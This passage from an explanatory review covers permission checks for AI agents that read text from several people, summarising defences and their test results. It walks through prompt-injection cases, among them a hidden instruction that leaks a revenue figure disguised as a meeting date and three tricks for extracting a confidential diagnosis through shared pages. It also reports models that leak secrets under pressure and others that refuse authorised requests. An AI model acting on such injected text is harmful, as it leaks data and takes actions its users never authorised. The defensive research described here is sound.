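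Motwani then labelled each note with its sources and showed the labels to the models. The attack success rate fell to 1% or less for four models, but GPT-6.1 Terra still acted on 15% of the planted items and Llama 4 Maverick on 67%. When the software enforced the labels itself, no attack succeeded against five of the models. About 5% succeeded against Llama, all because the simulated user approved a bad request when asked to confirm it. The attacks were fixed templates that did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

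In the version with only visible labels, the software could merge a fact from the user with one from an outside email. The merged note counted as untrusted, so the more cautious models asked the user to repeat information. With no attacker present, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70% of requests without involving the user, down from 100% with no labels. The enforced version never merged trusted notes with untrusted ones, and every model reached 86%. Storing notes from different people separately therefore helps keep the contributor sets small. It also makes errors easier to repair, because the software can remove everything from a malicious source only if the notes still record their sources.

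### Possible authors and actual authors

When a document's edit history is missing, counting everyone who could have edited it as a contributor is safe but blocks legitimate work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of building the set of contributors on 351 symbolic cases, each a small description of principals, permissions and a task. The agent could complete the task securely in 208 cases and should be blocked in 95, while the other 48 were vulnerable to privilege escalation.

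| Who counts as a contributor | Mean size of the set | Legitimate tasks refused | Vulnerable cases let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the content | 8.62 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| The actual contributors, from authenticated records | 3.08 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

An agent that borrows its user's permissions counts only the requester, and this approach failed in every vulnerable case. Counting every possible author prevented all of these failures but made the agent refuse about one legitimate task in six. Suppose Dana and another support lead write a refund policy in a folder that the whole engineering team can edit. Eli has never opened the file, but he could have changed it, so the agent may not issue a refund. If an authenticated edit history shows that only the two leads wrote the text, the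 agent can issue the refund. The intersection rule was the same throughout, so the 35 refusals came from poor information about authorship.

This comparison did not use a language model, and a real one might refuse some tasks on its own. The cases were constructed, so the proportions do not predict how many tasks a real office would lose. The perfect score for authenticated authorship is expected, because the rule's input was the actual contributors. The comparison shows how much a good record helps, but it does not test how easily a firm can get one.

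A cryptographic signature on a memory entry can prove that an authorised component wrote it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that this does not prove the entry is true, because an attacker who takes over a plugin can produce false entries with valid signatures. The signature identifies only the plugin, but the contributor set should include whoever controls the plugin or wrote the text it processed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering.

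### Tracking smaller pieces of text

Even with perfect authorship records, a single set of contributors for a whole session grows as the agent reads more. Several designs track individual notes, parts of a page or the influence of a single source to keep the set smaller, but each can leave out someone whose content influenced the agent.

#### Individual memories

*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that labels each memory separately. It describes a session containing a preference the user stated, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. If the software kept one label for the whole session, everything saved from it would count as both untrusted, because of the web page, and secret, because of the email. The agent could then hardly use the user's preference, even though it is neither untrusted nor secret.

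AgentKernel instead divides the conversation into segments with known sources, picks out possible memories, and decides which segments support each one. It then searches for the least restrictive label under which each memory is still valid, while keeping any loss of usefulness within a set limit. The search may return several labels if none is stricter than the others. The preference could then remain trusted and public, while a note based on the email would be secret.

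Zou and colleagues admit that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between segments, causing a memory to get too lenient a label. A single label for the session does not have this weakness. Zou and colleagues rely on separate limits on what the agent's tools can do to contain such mistakes. Their paper describes an architecture but reports no tests of it.

A deeper problem is that the method looks for the segments that support a memory, while the intersection rule needs everyone who influenced it. Wang and colleagues draw this distinction in general terms, noting that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Suppose Farah's email causes the model to save one of Eli's remarks and ignore another. The saved note rests entirely on Eli's words, so a search for support would name only Eli. But Farah influenced which remark was saved, much as the mail gateway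 selected what the agent read. Separate labels are safer if the software uses a separate model call to write each note and gives that call only the segments the note may draw on. Farah then cannot affect a note about Eli's remarks unless her email influenced which segments the software selected.

#### Parts of a web page

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues at UC Berkeley, 2026) uses a language model to label each part of a web page as the work of the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an external source such as an advertiser. A browser stores a page as a tree, with the whole page at the root, sections branching off it, and individual buttons and pieces of text further out. The model receives only the part being labeled and the branches leading to it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page cannot affect the label. A part can never be more trusted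 than the section that contains it. Once a heading such as "Reviews" marks a section as users' work, everything inside gets the same label without the model processing it.

A separate check determines whether the user's task needs each button, link and form field, again using only the branches leading to that element. Ordinary software then deletes what the task does not need and makes necessary outside content read-only.

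The design depends on outsiders' text rarely leading to an element that the agent can click or fill in. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 instances of such text on 5,664 pages and found that 1.2% led to one. In most of these, a heading or similar clue came first, leaving 94 instances (0.10%) in which an attacker's text could reach the model before the model assigned the decisive label. In tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it.

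Prismata's labels are informed guesses from the page's structure, not records of authorship. An expert labelled 20 pages by hand for comparison. The expert would also have allowed at least 93% of the elements that each of the six tested models left available. Villa and Tan warn that even when the average is good, a critical element can still be mislabelled.

If the software deletes an advert before the agent sees the page, the advertiser's text never reaches the agent, so he can be left out of the contributor set. If the software only makes a review read-only, the review stays in the agent's context. Its author cannot get the agent to click on anything inside the review, but he can still affect which product the agent buys, so he remains a contributor. Villa and Tan exclude fake reviews from the attacks Prismata is meant to stop.

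#### Influence that leaves no copied words

A source can influence an agent's action even when the action contains none of the source's words. For example, an agent might read a search result describing a supposed company procedure and, as a result, send its work to a different service. The agent writes the message itself, so comparing it with the search result would find no shared text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and one colleague, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system designed to detect both this kind of influence and ordinary copying.

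NeuroTaint records what the agent reads, stores, retrieves and does, and keeps the sources of each memory across sessions. For each sensitive action, it first looks for copied or paraphrased text from an outside source. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as a statement that a search found nothing relevant, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. A "no" suggests that the source influenced the action.

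Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. Outside text influenced the action in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real cases found, with 1 being perfect. FIDES, an earlier system that mainly checks whether a path exists from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, scored 0.522. Of the 40 cases that required the replacement test, NeuroTaint found 37 and FIDES found 17.

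Ten of the 13 missed cases involved text that the agent had repeatedly paraphrased or retrieved from memory much later, or that was otherwise hard to match by meaning. The replacement test can also miss contributors because it removes only one source at a time. If two emails contain the same transfer request and either would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so the test identifies neither as a contributor.

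NeuroTaint examines a run after it has finished, so it cannot block an action. A firm could use it to find contributors missing from its records and then correct the records. Using it during a run to remove people from the set of contributors would be riskier, because whenever it missed someone's influence, the agent would get permissions it would not have had with the full set.

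## Look up what each contributor may do

Once the software knows that Dana, Eli and Farah all influenced an action, it has to find out whether each of them may take it. For every proposed action, it goes through the contributors one at a time:

1. Match the author recorded on the text to an account.
2. Collect the permissions that the account has, either directly or through groups and roles.
3. Check whether they cover this action on this particular record, file or recipient.
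4. Refuse the action if any contributor lacks permission or has no matching account or default.

Only current permissions count. If the firm withdrew Dana's refund authority this morning, an email she wrote last week no longer supports a refund.

### Match people to accounts

People often have different account names in different systems. Google Cloud's *Map external identities*, a guide for companies that connect their own applications to Gemini Enterprise, describes an employee who is JaneDoe@example.com in the company directory and JDoe in an in-house application. The directory may have no record that both accounts are hers, so the company uploads a table linking them. For groups, Google recommends using the permanent ID in this table, because a group's name could change.

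Suppose Dana writes in the ticket system as "dsmith", a name the refund system doesn't recognise. Unless the table links "dsmith" to Dana, the software finds no refund permission for that name and blocks a refund that Dana is allowed to issue. A wrong link is more dangerous. If the table links Farah's account to Dana, the software gives Farah's emails Dana's permissions.

Microsoft lets administrators link accounts with a formula, for example one that builds a staff address from a first and last name. A preview tests the formula on five random users, and the administrator can continue even if some fail to match. The same formula applies to everyone, and the administrator cannot change it after publication. In a search tool, a person without a match sees fewer results. But under the intersection rule, dropping an unmatched contributor would let the agent do more, so the software must refuse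 the action or apply a default.

Groups need matching too. Microsoft's *Use external groups to manage permissions to Copilot connectors data sources* explains that products such as Salesforce and Confluence have groups whose members the central directory does not list. The company has to copy the membership and keep the copy up to date, or someone who has left a group will keep its permissions in the copy. Two groups with the same name may also have different members. In an example from Oso's *Authorization in LLM Applications*, a wiki's engineering team includes managers who have no account in the company's code system.

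Oso, which sells authorisation software, compares three ways for a chatbot to check permissions held in another company's system. The chatbot can request each item as the user and see whether the other system refuses. This is always up to date but slow. At Notion's limit of three requests a second, checking 100 items takes over half a minute. The chatbot's owner can instead copy the access lists, but most systems offer no way to export them. Or the owner can copy the rules behind the lists, which leaves less data to keep current but requires rebuilding the other system's logic.

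An agent about to take one action has only a few contributors to check, so speed matters less. But while it can make a request as Dana, who is using it, it has no credentials for Eli or Farah. It needs a way to check Eli's permission for the action without attempting it as Eli. If the other system doesn't offer a way to do this, the firm has to keep a copy of the lists or rules.

### Contributors with no clear answer

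Some contributors have no account, or have one whose listed permissions are misleading. The firm has to choose a default in advance for each kind of such contributor.

| Contributor | Strict default and its cost | Looser default and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no account | No permissions. Any stranger's email stops the agent. | One list of permissions for all outsiders. A stranger gets whatever a regular customer needs. |
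| Person with two accounts | Both accounts need the permission. The agent refuses work the person may do. | Combine the permissions. Anyone who breaks into the weaker account gets the permissions of both. |
| Group address | Only what every member may do. One junior member can remove most permissions. | Whatever the group's manager may do. Any member can borrow the manager's authority. |
| Former employee | No permissions. Everything the person wrote blocks the agent. | Permissions from the day of writing. Text planted before a dismissal keeps its authority. |
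| Another company's agent | Outsiders' permissions only. It cannot do all that its user could. | Its user's permissions. Whoever wrote the text it read gets them too. |
| Vendor who wrote the system prompt | No permissions. The agent can never act. | The firm's full permissions. So does any later change by the vendor. |

**Outsiders.** A firm can match an outsider's verified email address to a customer record, which is better than using one list of permissions for everybody. Farah could then view her own ticket, but a stranger could not. This matching is not always possible. For example, Reveal says its Onna product does not map the identities of people who join a client's Slack workspace from another organisation.

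**Group addresses.** If the mail system records which member sent a message, the software can use that person's permissions. Otherwise, it can reasonably use the permissions the firm has granted to the group as a whole, since every member has them unless the firm has made individual exceptions. This misses permissions that all the members hold separately.

A former employee's closed account has no permissions, so a few years of staff turnover could leave an agent unable to act on much of the company wiki. A current employee can review an important page and take responsibility for it, but this takes staff time.

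**Another company's agent.** Suppose Farah's employer runs an agent that writes to the support desk on her behalf. *SemaClaw* (2026) explains that a name is enough to identify an agent within a single installation, but an agent from elsewhere needs a credential that the receiving system can verify. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a way to exchange one organisation's token for another's while preserving the original user's identity. The exchanged token can show that the agent works for Farah, but not whose text the agent read before writing. The firm should therefore allow an action only if both Farah and outsiders in general may take it, unless it gets a record of those authors that it trusts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists other unsolved problems, including who may vouch for an agent and how quickly partners learn that a credential is no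 longer valid.

**Vendors.** A vendor's instructions are in the context on every run, so the vendor's permissions limit everything the agent does. The firm can review one version of the instructions, adopt it as its own, and repeat the review whenever the vendor changes them. It is less work to give the vendor only the permissions its product needs, so that even a malicious update to a scheduling agent could not make it issue refunds.

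### Why an action must include its target

The support desk's table lists actions by name, such as "issue a refund", which can grant too much. Suppose Dana and Eli each have the permission "delete own files". Dana's agent reads a note by Eli and proposes to delete one of Dana's files. Intersecting their permissions by name allows the deletion, but Eli isn't allowed to delete Dana's file, and his note may be the reason the agent proposed it.

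| Action | Dana | Eli | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete own files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete Dana's file | Yes | No | No |
| Delete Eli's file | No | Yes | No |

"Own" means different files for each person. Let T(u, a) be the set of targets on which principal u may take action a. Comparing names only checks that T(u, a) is not empty for any contributor. The correct test for a particular target r is:

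r ∈ T(u, a) for every u in X

Dana's set contains only her files and Eli's contains only his. The sets have no file in common, so the agent may not delete any of these files. The agent uses Dana's account, so the file system's own check would stop it from deleting Eli's files but not Dana's.

The same error occurs with amounts. If Dana may refund up to £500 and another support lead up to £200, both may "issue a refund", but only Dana may issue one for £300. An agent influenced by both must keep to the lower limit. Similarly, two account managers can both have permission to "update customer records" but have no customers in common. When an agent serves several customer organisations, the target must also identify the organisation.

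The theorem in *Conflux* does not rule out these errors because it uses action names without arguments. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt separately check every contributor against each argument that determines what the action affects. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes that permissions describe effects instead of tools. An effect names the action, the resource, the recipients and, where relevant, the amount. The service provides a signed list of the effects each call could have. If the service can only describe the tool in general, the software must refuse the call unless every effect the tool could have is permitted.

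### Who supplied each argument

Software can also check where an argument came from. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that permits a payment the user requested but rejects one whose recipient came from a document. Both payments use the same tool, and the user might be allowed to make either.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to every argument of a tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should not determine the recipient. A check on the whole call cannot distinguish the two, so it must either block the task or let the page redirect the email. The paper's system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and records the sources of its value. It allows outside text to supply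 content but not a target.

Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted attacks. With the three strongest of five models, no attack succeeded and the agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks. That was 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL, an earlier defence with the same security score. When given the correct sources, PACT also made no mistakes on a smaller set of diagnostic cases. On 20 real MCP tools, however, its automatic labelling was correct for 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources.

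PACT can't replace the intersection rule, because it doesn't cover an attack that persuades the model to choose a harmful tool and fill in its arguments with trusted values, such as a refund to the right customer that nobody wanted. The intersection rule covers this attack because it counts Farah as a contributor to the whole call. But PACT catches a bad recipient when everyone involved may send email, which the intersection rule misses.

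Checking arguments has limits of its own:

- Someone must mark which arguments matter. If warehouse staff follow delivery addresses typed into a "notes" field, the software has to check that field as a recipient.
- Permission for an argument does not show that the user wanted the action, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the newest record in a list. Once the agent has done so, another record is the newest. If the agent reads the list again, the same rule lets it delete that one too.
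- Outside text can still choose among permitted values. In an example from Wei and Xiong, an injected document tells the agent to copy a report to Bob. If the user permitted only Alice, the software refuses. If the user permitted both, the document can select Bob.
- Another tool may have the same result. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, found that restricting one tool need not restrict what an agent can achieve. A £200 limit on refunds does little if the agent can issue unlimited store credit.

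### The more common intersection: user, agent and task

Developers already use the phrase "permission intersection" for something else. In the usual version, described in Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, an application acting for a user may do only what both are permitted to do. An administrator might let an application update every employee's profile, but a user who may change only her own profile can't use it to change anyone else's. Oso adds the task as a third limit, so a chatbot searching for source code cannot also edit it, even if both the chatbot and its user have permission to.

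In 2026, Red Hat demonstrated a version in which access depends on both the user's and the agent's permissions. In the demonstration, Bob, an employee, belongs to Finance and Admin and can read three of five documents: a financial report, the admin policies and a public summary. He delegates to an agent that may read Finance and Engineering documents. Bob and the agent share only Finance, so through the agent he can read only the financial report and the public summary. Even an agent with access to every department could not show him the HR guidelines, because he may not read them himself.

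If Bob's agent calls another agent, the access token lists the whole chain, and the policy software intersects the permissions of everyone in it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that recording the chain of delegation does not by itself reduce anyone's authority, so the intersection is necessary. Red Hat's software refuses any agent request that has no user in the chain, which avoids the danger of an empty set.

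Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, work out the task's share of the permissions automatically. Their system relies on OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without the password. Each service groups its operations into scopes, such as "read calendar events". The agent submits a plan of its tool calls, and MiniScope finds the least powerful set of scopes that covers them. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a larger total than necessary, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations can be authorised through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. MiniScope therefore solves for the whole plan at once:

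minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that the chosen scopes cover every planned call

Here x(v) is 1 if the system chooses scope v and 0 if not, and the cost of a scope depends on how many operations it allows. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scopes for one use, for the session or permanently. Software outside the model checks each call against the approved scopes.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on simulated requests to ten real applications, where it added 1% to 6% to the running time. They also had language models choose the scopes. In tasks across several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than MiniScope's, and those of Qwen 3, an open model, allowed more than twice as many as MiniScope's. They also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes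 covering 50 operations when 32 were enough, and could delete emails although its interface described it as read-only. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

MiniScope limits the agent's permissions to what its plan requires, but an outsider may have influenced the plan. In one example, an email about a film night contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest scope that includes it. The user can refuse this scope when prompted, but if they had already approved full access to Gmail, MiniScope would not prompt them and the deletion would go through. MiniScope also does not stop an attacker from changing the arguments of a permitted call, such as the recipient of an email. Zhu and colleagues suggest limiting the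 target as well, but warn that users who face many detailed requests may approve them without reading them.

### Combining the two intersections

Suppose Dana asks her agent to resolve Farah's billing complaint in the ticket system. The firm lets the agent use all four of its tools, and the task needs every action except emailing people outside the firm.

| Action | Dana | Agent | Task | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
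| View the ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update the record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Issue a refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send an outside email | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The common version uses the Dana, Agent and Task columns. It allows the first three actions, and these permissions don't change when the agent reads Farah's email. If the email leads the model to attempt a refund, the software allows it because Dana, the agent and the task all have that permission. The software checks the permissions of whoever started the work, not those of whoever wrote the text, so it never removes Farah's influence.

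The intersection rule uses the Dana and Farah columns. As before, it removes the refund and the update but leaves outside email. The task limit removes that too. With both in force, the agent may only view the ticket:

Allowed = Agent ∩ Task ∩ Permitted(X)

Dana needs no separate term because the user is always in X. The agent and task limits also reduce the harm from the model's own mistakes when Dana is the only contributor. The software should set the task limit from Dana's request before the agent reads anything else. Otherwise, Farah's email could influence that limit.

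### Give a contributor a missing permission

If Dana wants Farah's email to lead to a refund, she can explicitly give Farah that permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe such a delegation as a record of who gives the permission, who receives it, and which operation, resource and argument it covers. It has an expiry date, its issuer can revoke it or limit it to a single use, and it can't permit anything the issuer isn't allowed to do.

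Dana might record that Farah may cause one refund of up to £40 on order 1182 before Friday, which the software adds to Farah's permissions. When the agent then proposes a £35 refund on that order, both contributors have permission and the refund goes through. A refund on another order still fails. If the agent has also read Eli's notes, Eli needs a similar grant, because he has no authority over refunds either. Dana also accepts the risk that, until Friday, Farah can obtain that refund, but nothing more, with a false story.

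An ordinary request is too vague to serve as a grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example "triage these tickets". That request states a goal, and the model has to infer which operations, records and recipients it covers. A claim in Farah's email that Dana has approved the refund is not a grant either. In Wei and Xiong's design, grants are signed and reach the software separately from the text the model reads, so nobody can forge one by writing an email.

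Wei and Xiong also prove that permissions cannot grow as people or agents pass them on, provided each new grant covers the same effects as the previous one or fewer, with the same conditions or stricter ones. The proof concerns each effect separately, so it doesn't limit how many times an effect happens. If two agents each receive permission for one purchase, they may make two between them. To prevent this, the software has to mark a single-use grant as used in the same step that checks it.

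Revocation is harder when somebody has received the same permission from two people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that removes only the revoked grant and keeps access while another independent grant remains valid. If two support leads have each authorised Farah's refund, it stays authorised when one of them withdraws approval.

Dana must issue the grant herself, outside the agent's session. If her agent could issue it after reading Farah's email, Farah could persuade the agent to give her the permission and then use it. The intersection rule prevents this if the software treats delegation like any other action, because Farah has no right to delegate refunds. Conflux currently blocks all delegation at runtime. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have checked their delegation rules only on small formal models, and their confinement theorem covers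 only the permissions already in the organisation's access-control system.

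## Check who will see the output

The intersection rule limits what an agent may do, but not what it may tell people. At the support desk, Dana's agent may still send outside email after reading Farah's message. Suppose it has also read Dana's private notes, which list the discounts she has promised to other customers. The email can now reveal those discounts to Farah, because the rule covers whether the agent may send an email, not whether the recipient may see what is in it. The theorem in Conflux leaves out messages, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say it is "not an exfiltration result".

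### Why the order of reading matters for secrets

A firm might try to close this gap by applying the intersection rule to reading as well. The agent could then open a document only if every contributor so far is allowed to open it. Whether this protects Dana's notes depends on what the agent reads first.

| Step | Private notes first | Farah's email first |
|---|---|---|
| First document | The agent opens the notes, since Dana is the only contributor | The agent opens the email, and Farah becomes a contributor |
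| Second document | The agent opens the email, and Farah becomes a contributor | The agent may not open the notes, because Farah may not |
| Outside email | Allowed, with the notes in the context | Allowed, without the notes |

In either order, the agent ends up with permission to send outside email but not to open the notes. But if it read the notes first, their text is already in its context. Withdrawing access to the file then doesn't prevent a leak, because the agent can repeat the text without reopening the file. Anything it writes afterward could contain the notes, including summaries and memory entries that it loads in later sessions.

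Reading Farah's email first protects the notes, but it also prevents Dana from having the agent consult her own notes about the ticket, even for an answer that only she will see.

### The recipient check

The recipient check restricts where the output goes instead of what the agent reads. Output may go only to people who may read everything that went into it. Let S be the set of sources behind an output, and let R(s) be the people who may read source s. Then:

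Audience(S) = the set of people v for whom v ∈ R(s) for every s in S

The software normally has to count the whole context as S, because the model could have drawn on any part of it. Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah may all read the ticket, Dana and Eli may read Eli's notes, and only Dana may read her private notes. After reading the ticket, the agent may write to any of the three. After reading Eli's notes, it may write only to Dana and Eli, and after reading Dana's private notes, only to Dana. The order of reading no longer matters. The agent may read Farah's email and Dana's private notes in either order, but after reading both it may not write to Farah.

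As with an empty set of contributors, the software must refuse if it has no record of the sources.

Applied literally, the check would also block ordinary work. Only Dana may read her own request, so the agent could never email anyone on her behalf. Anyone with the right to release a text therefore needs a way to release it. If Dana types a reply and tells the agent to send it to Farah, that instruction releases the reply, but not any private notes the agent read along the way.

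### Integrity and confidentiality

| | Intersection rule | Recipient check |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights count | Those who wrote the text | Those who will see the output |
| What the rights cover | Actions | Data |
| Effect of reading more | Fewer permitted actions | Fewer permitted recipients |
| Harm it prevents | Someone causes an action he may not take | Someone learns something he may not read |
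| Older counterpart | Biba's integrity levels | Bell and LaPadula's secrecy levels |

An agent needs both the intersection rule and the recipient check. Suppose it has read only Farah's email and proposes to refund her order. The refund passes the recipient check because it reveals nothing Farah isn't allowed to know, but the intersection rule blocks it because she isn't allowed to issue refunds. The email about other customers' discounts passes the intersection rule but fails the recipient check.

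Computer security researchers call these two concerns integrity and confidentiality. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model from the 1970s ranks information by secrecy. Under its "no write down" rule, a program that has read secret material may not write to a less secret place, where people without clearance could read the output. Biba's model reverses this rule to protect trusted information. A letter from a stranger about Dana's health would be both secret and untrusted, so neither ranking can replace the other.

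*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) adapts "no write down" to agents using three levels: the protected person's records, the agent's working memory, and outside destinations. Three levels are enough when the goal is to keep one person's secrets from outsiders. In an office, rights to read, like permissions for actions, can't always be ranked, so the recipient check needs a list of who may read each source.

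Conflux keeps its checks on reading, visibility and consent separate from the intersection rule. An action must pass all of them, and consent to a disclosure cannot replace a missing permission.

### The argument for participant-aware access control

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, argues that an AI assistant should check the permissions of everyone in an interaction before any material reaches the model. Its main example is an email assistant that searches the user's mailbox for useful background. Bob, who cannot read Alice's mailbox, emails her to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in his email tells the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it.

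A filter that looks for confidential figures in outgoing mail would find only a date. A detector might catch the hidden text, but it will sometimes miss it. CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads outside text, doesn't stop the attack either, according to Bhatt and colleagues. As in Conflux, the text alone isn't enough to decide whether the agent should answer, because Alice's manager could send the same request and should get an answer.

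They conclude that the assistant may retrieve only what both Alice and Bob may read. If Bob copies in Charlie, the rule covers Charlie too. In a shared document, it covers everyone who can read the document. Bob's attack then fails however he words it, because the model never receives the revenue figure and so cannot encode it.

The weak point is an exception for consent. An assistant that sends mail by itself must leave out any document Bob is not allowed to read, but one that shows Alice its drafts may use such a document with her explicit consent. In the example, Alice approved the draft, but her approval was worthless because she could not see the figure in it. The exception is safe only if the assistant asks her before retrieval and names both the document and the recipient, as in "Use Project X's revenue report in a reply to Bob?" Alice would probably refuse. But Farah is allowed to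 read almost none of the firm's internal documents, so Dana would face such a question for nearly every useful reply to Farah and might soon stop reading the questions.

The guarantee also depends on the access lists being correct. If someone has mistakenly opened the HR folder to the whole company, the assistant may quote it to every employee. Bhatt and colleagues leave incorrect and changing lists to future work, and they do not measure how many useful replies their rule would block.

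#### Models trained on company documents

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of documents, such as a company's own. The model can later repeat or paraphrase them, even if nobody puts them in its context. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training set. This is the recipient check with every training document counted as a source of every output.

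One restricted file in the training data can bar most of the staff from using a model. Suppose a firm trains a model on 1,000 support articles, which every employee may read, and ten HR files. Only people with access to all ten HR files may use the model. If the firm leaves those files out, every employee may use it, but it can't answer questions that depend on them.

A company therefore has to choose the documents and the users together, so that every chosen user may read every chosen document. Finding the choice with the most user-document pairs is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

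1. Take one of the access lists in use at the company.
2. Collect every document that everyone on the list may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Repeat for the other lists and keep the largest result.

Microsoft sells an initial version of this in Copilot Tuning. When no fine-tuned model suits everyone in an interaction, the assistant must use a public one instead. That would happen whenever Dana's agent wrote to a customer.

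### How often shared agents leak

In many shared agents, the model instead receives the secret along with instructions about who may have it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), first published in April and later extended to newer models, measured how well this works. In its access-control test, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. Some simulated users are allowed to have the information, and others try to get it by claiming false authority, applying pressure or playing a role. The study tested 26 models in conversations of up to ten rounds. The privacy score measures how well a model kept the secret from unauthorised users, and the utility score measures how well it served authorised ones.

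| Model | Privacy (out of 100) | Utility (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.2 kept the secret partly by being unhelpful, failing to serve more than half of the authorised requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them but disclosed something to an unauthorised user in 36.3% of conversations. GLM-5.3, an open model, did well at both keeping the secret and serving authorised requests, so the two aims don't have to conflict as sharply as they did in the other models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that may score differently.

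A model that passes a single-question test may fail later in a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 after the first round to 91.1 after the tenth.

The presence of other users also made some models protect privacy better and others worse. Yang and colleagues repeated the test for four models with the attacker as the only speaker. GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing in group chats, leaked in 32% of these conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better alone with the attacker. Its privacy score fell 6.6 points over the conversation, compared with 20.2 in a group. A firm therefore can't assume that a model's record in private chats will hold in group chats, or the reverse.

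#### Harness-MU

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, June 2026) moved decisions about access out of the model and ran the same kind of test. Ordinary software looks up what each user may have. A planning call to the model then decides how to answer each person, and a separate call writes each reply without access to the other users' conversations. The software then searches every reply for protected strings, such as a salary figure, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it contains one its recipient may not have.

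The four models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-35B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano. Without Harness-MU, their privacy scores ranged from 0.926 to 1.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. With it, all four scored 1.000. Utility rose from 0.257 to 0.589 for GPT-4.1 nano. The other three models had utility scores between 0.597 and 0.715 without Harness-MU and about 0.99 with it.

The perfect privacy score is weak evidence of protection against determined attackers. The test counts a reply as a leak if it contains a protected string, and Harness-MU removes replies that contain those same strings. If the string were "$7 million", a reply that encoded the figure as the date 7 May would pass both the search and the test. Before the final search, DeepSeek's privacy score was 0.932, barely above the 0.926 it had without Harness-MU, so separate conversations alone did little to protect the secret. The separate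 calls still included some of the confidential resource's context. Under the recipient check, a call that writes to an unauthorised user would receive none of it.

The gain in utility is more convincing. The final search did not block or add any authorised answers, so the improvement came from the planning and the separate conversations.

#### FlowSeal

Shim and colleagues (September 2026) tested a personal agent that deals with outsiders, not one that several colleagues share. In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. An earlier defence instructed the model to seek Mark's consent whenever somebody requested information. The researchers found three ways for Emily to get the diagnosis without appearing to request it:

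- She creates a shared page and invites the agent to fill in its section.
- She lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the statements it leaves are the true ones.
- She emails the agent to reply only with "completed", while a shared page tells it to write down the details there.

In tests with DeepSeek V3.2, these attacks obtained 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items under the earlier defence, and 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% under FlowSeal, the researchers' own system. In the shared-page attack, the leak rate was 1.9% with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack obtained 34.7% of the items under another defence and none under FlowSeal.

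FlowSeal stores each protected record with its owner and permitted recipients. Ordinary software tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. The recipient of a summary of two records needs clearance for both. If the recipient lacks clearance, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records and returns one word, "safe" or "blocked". This model does not receive the conversation, so Emily cannot argue with it directly.

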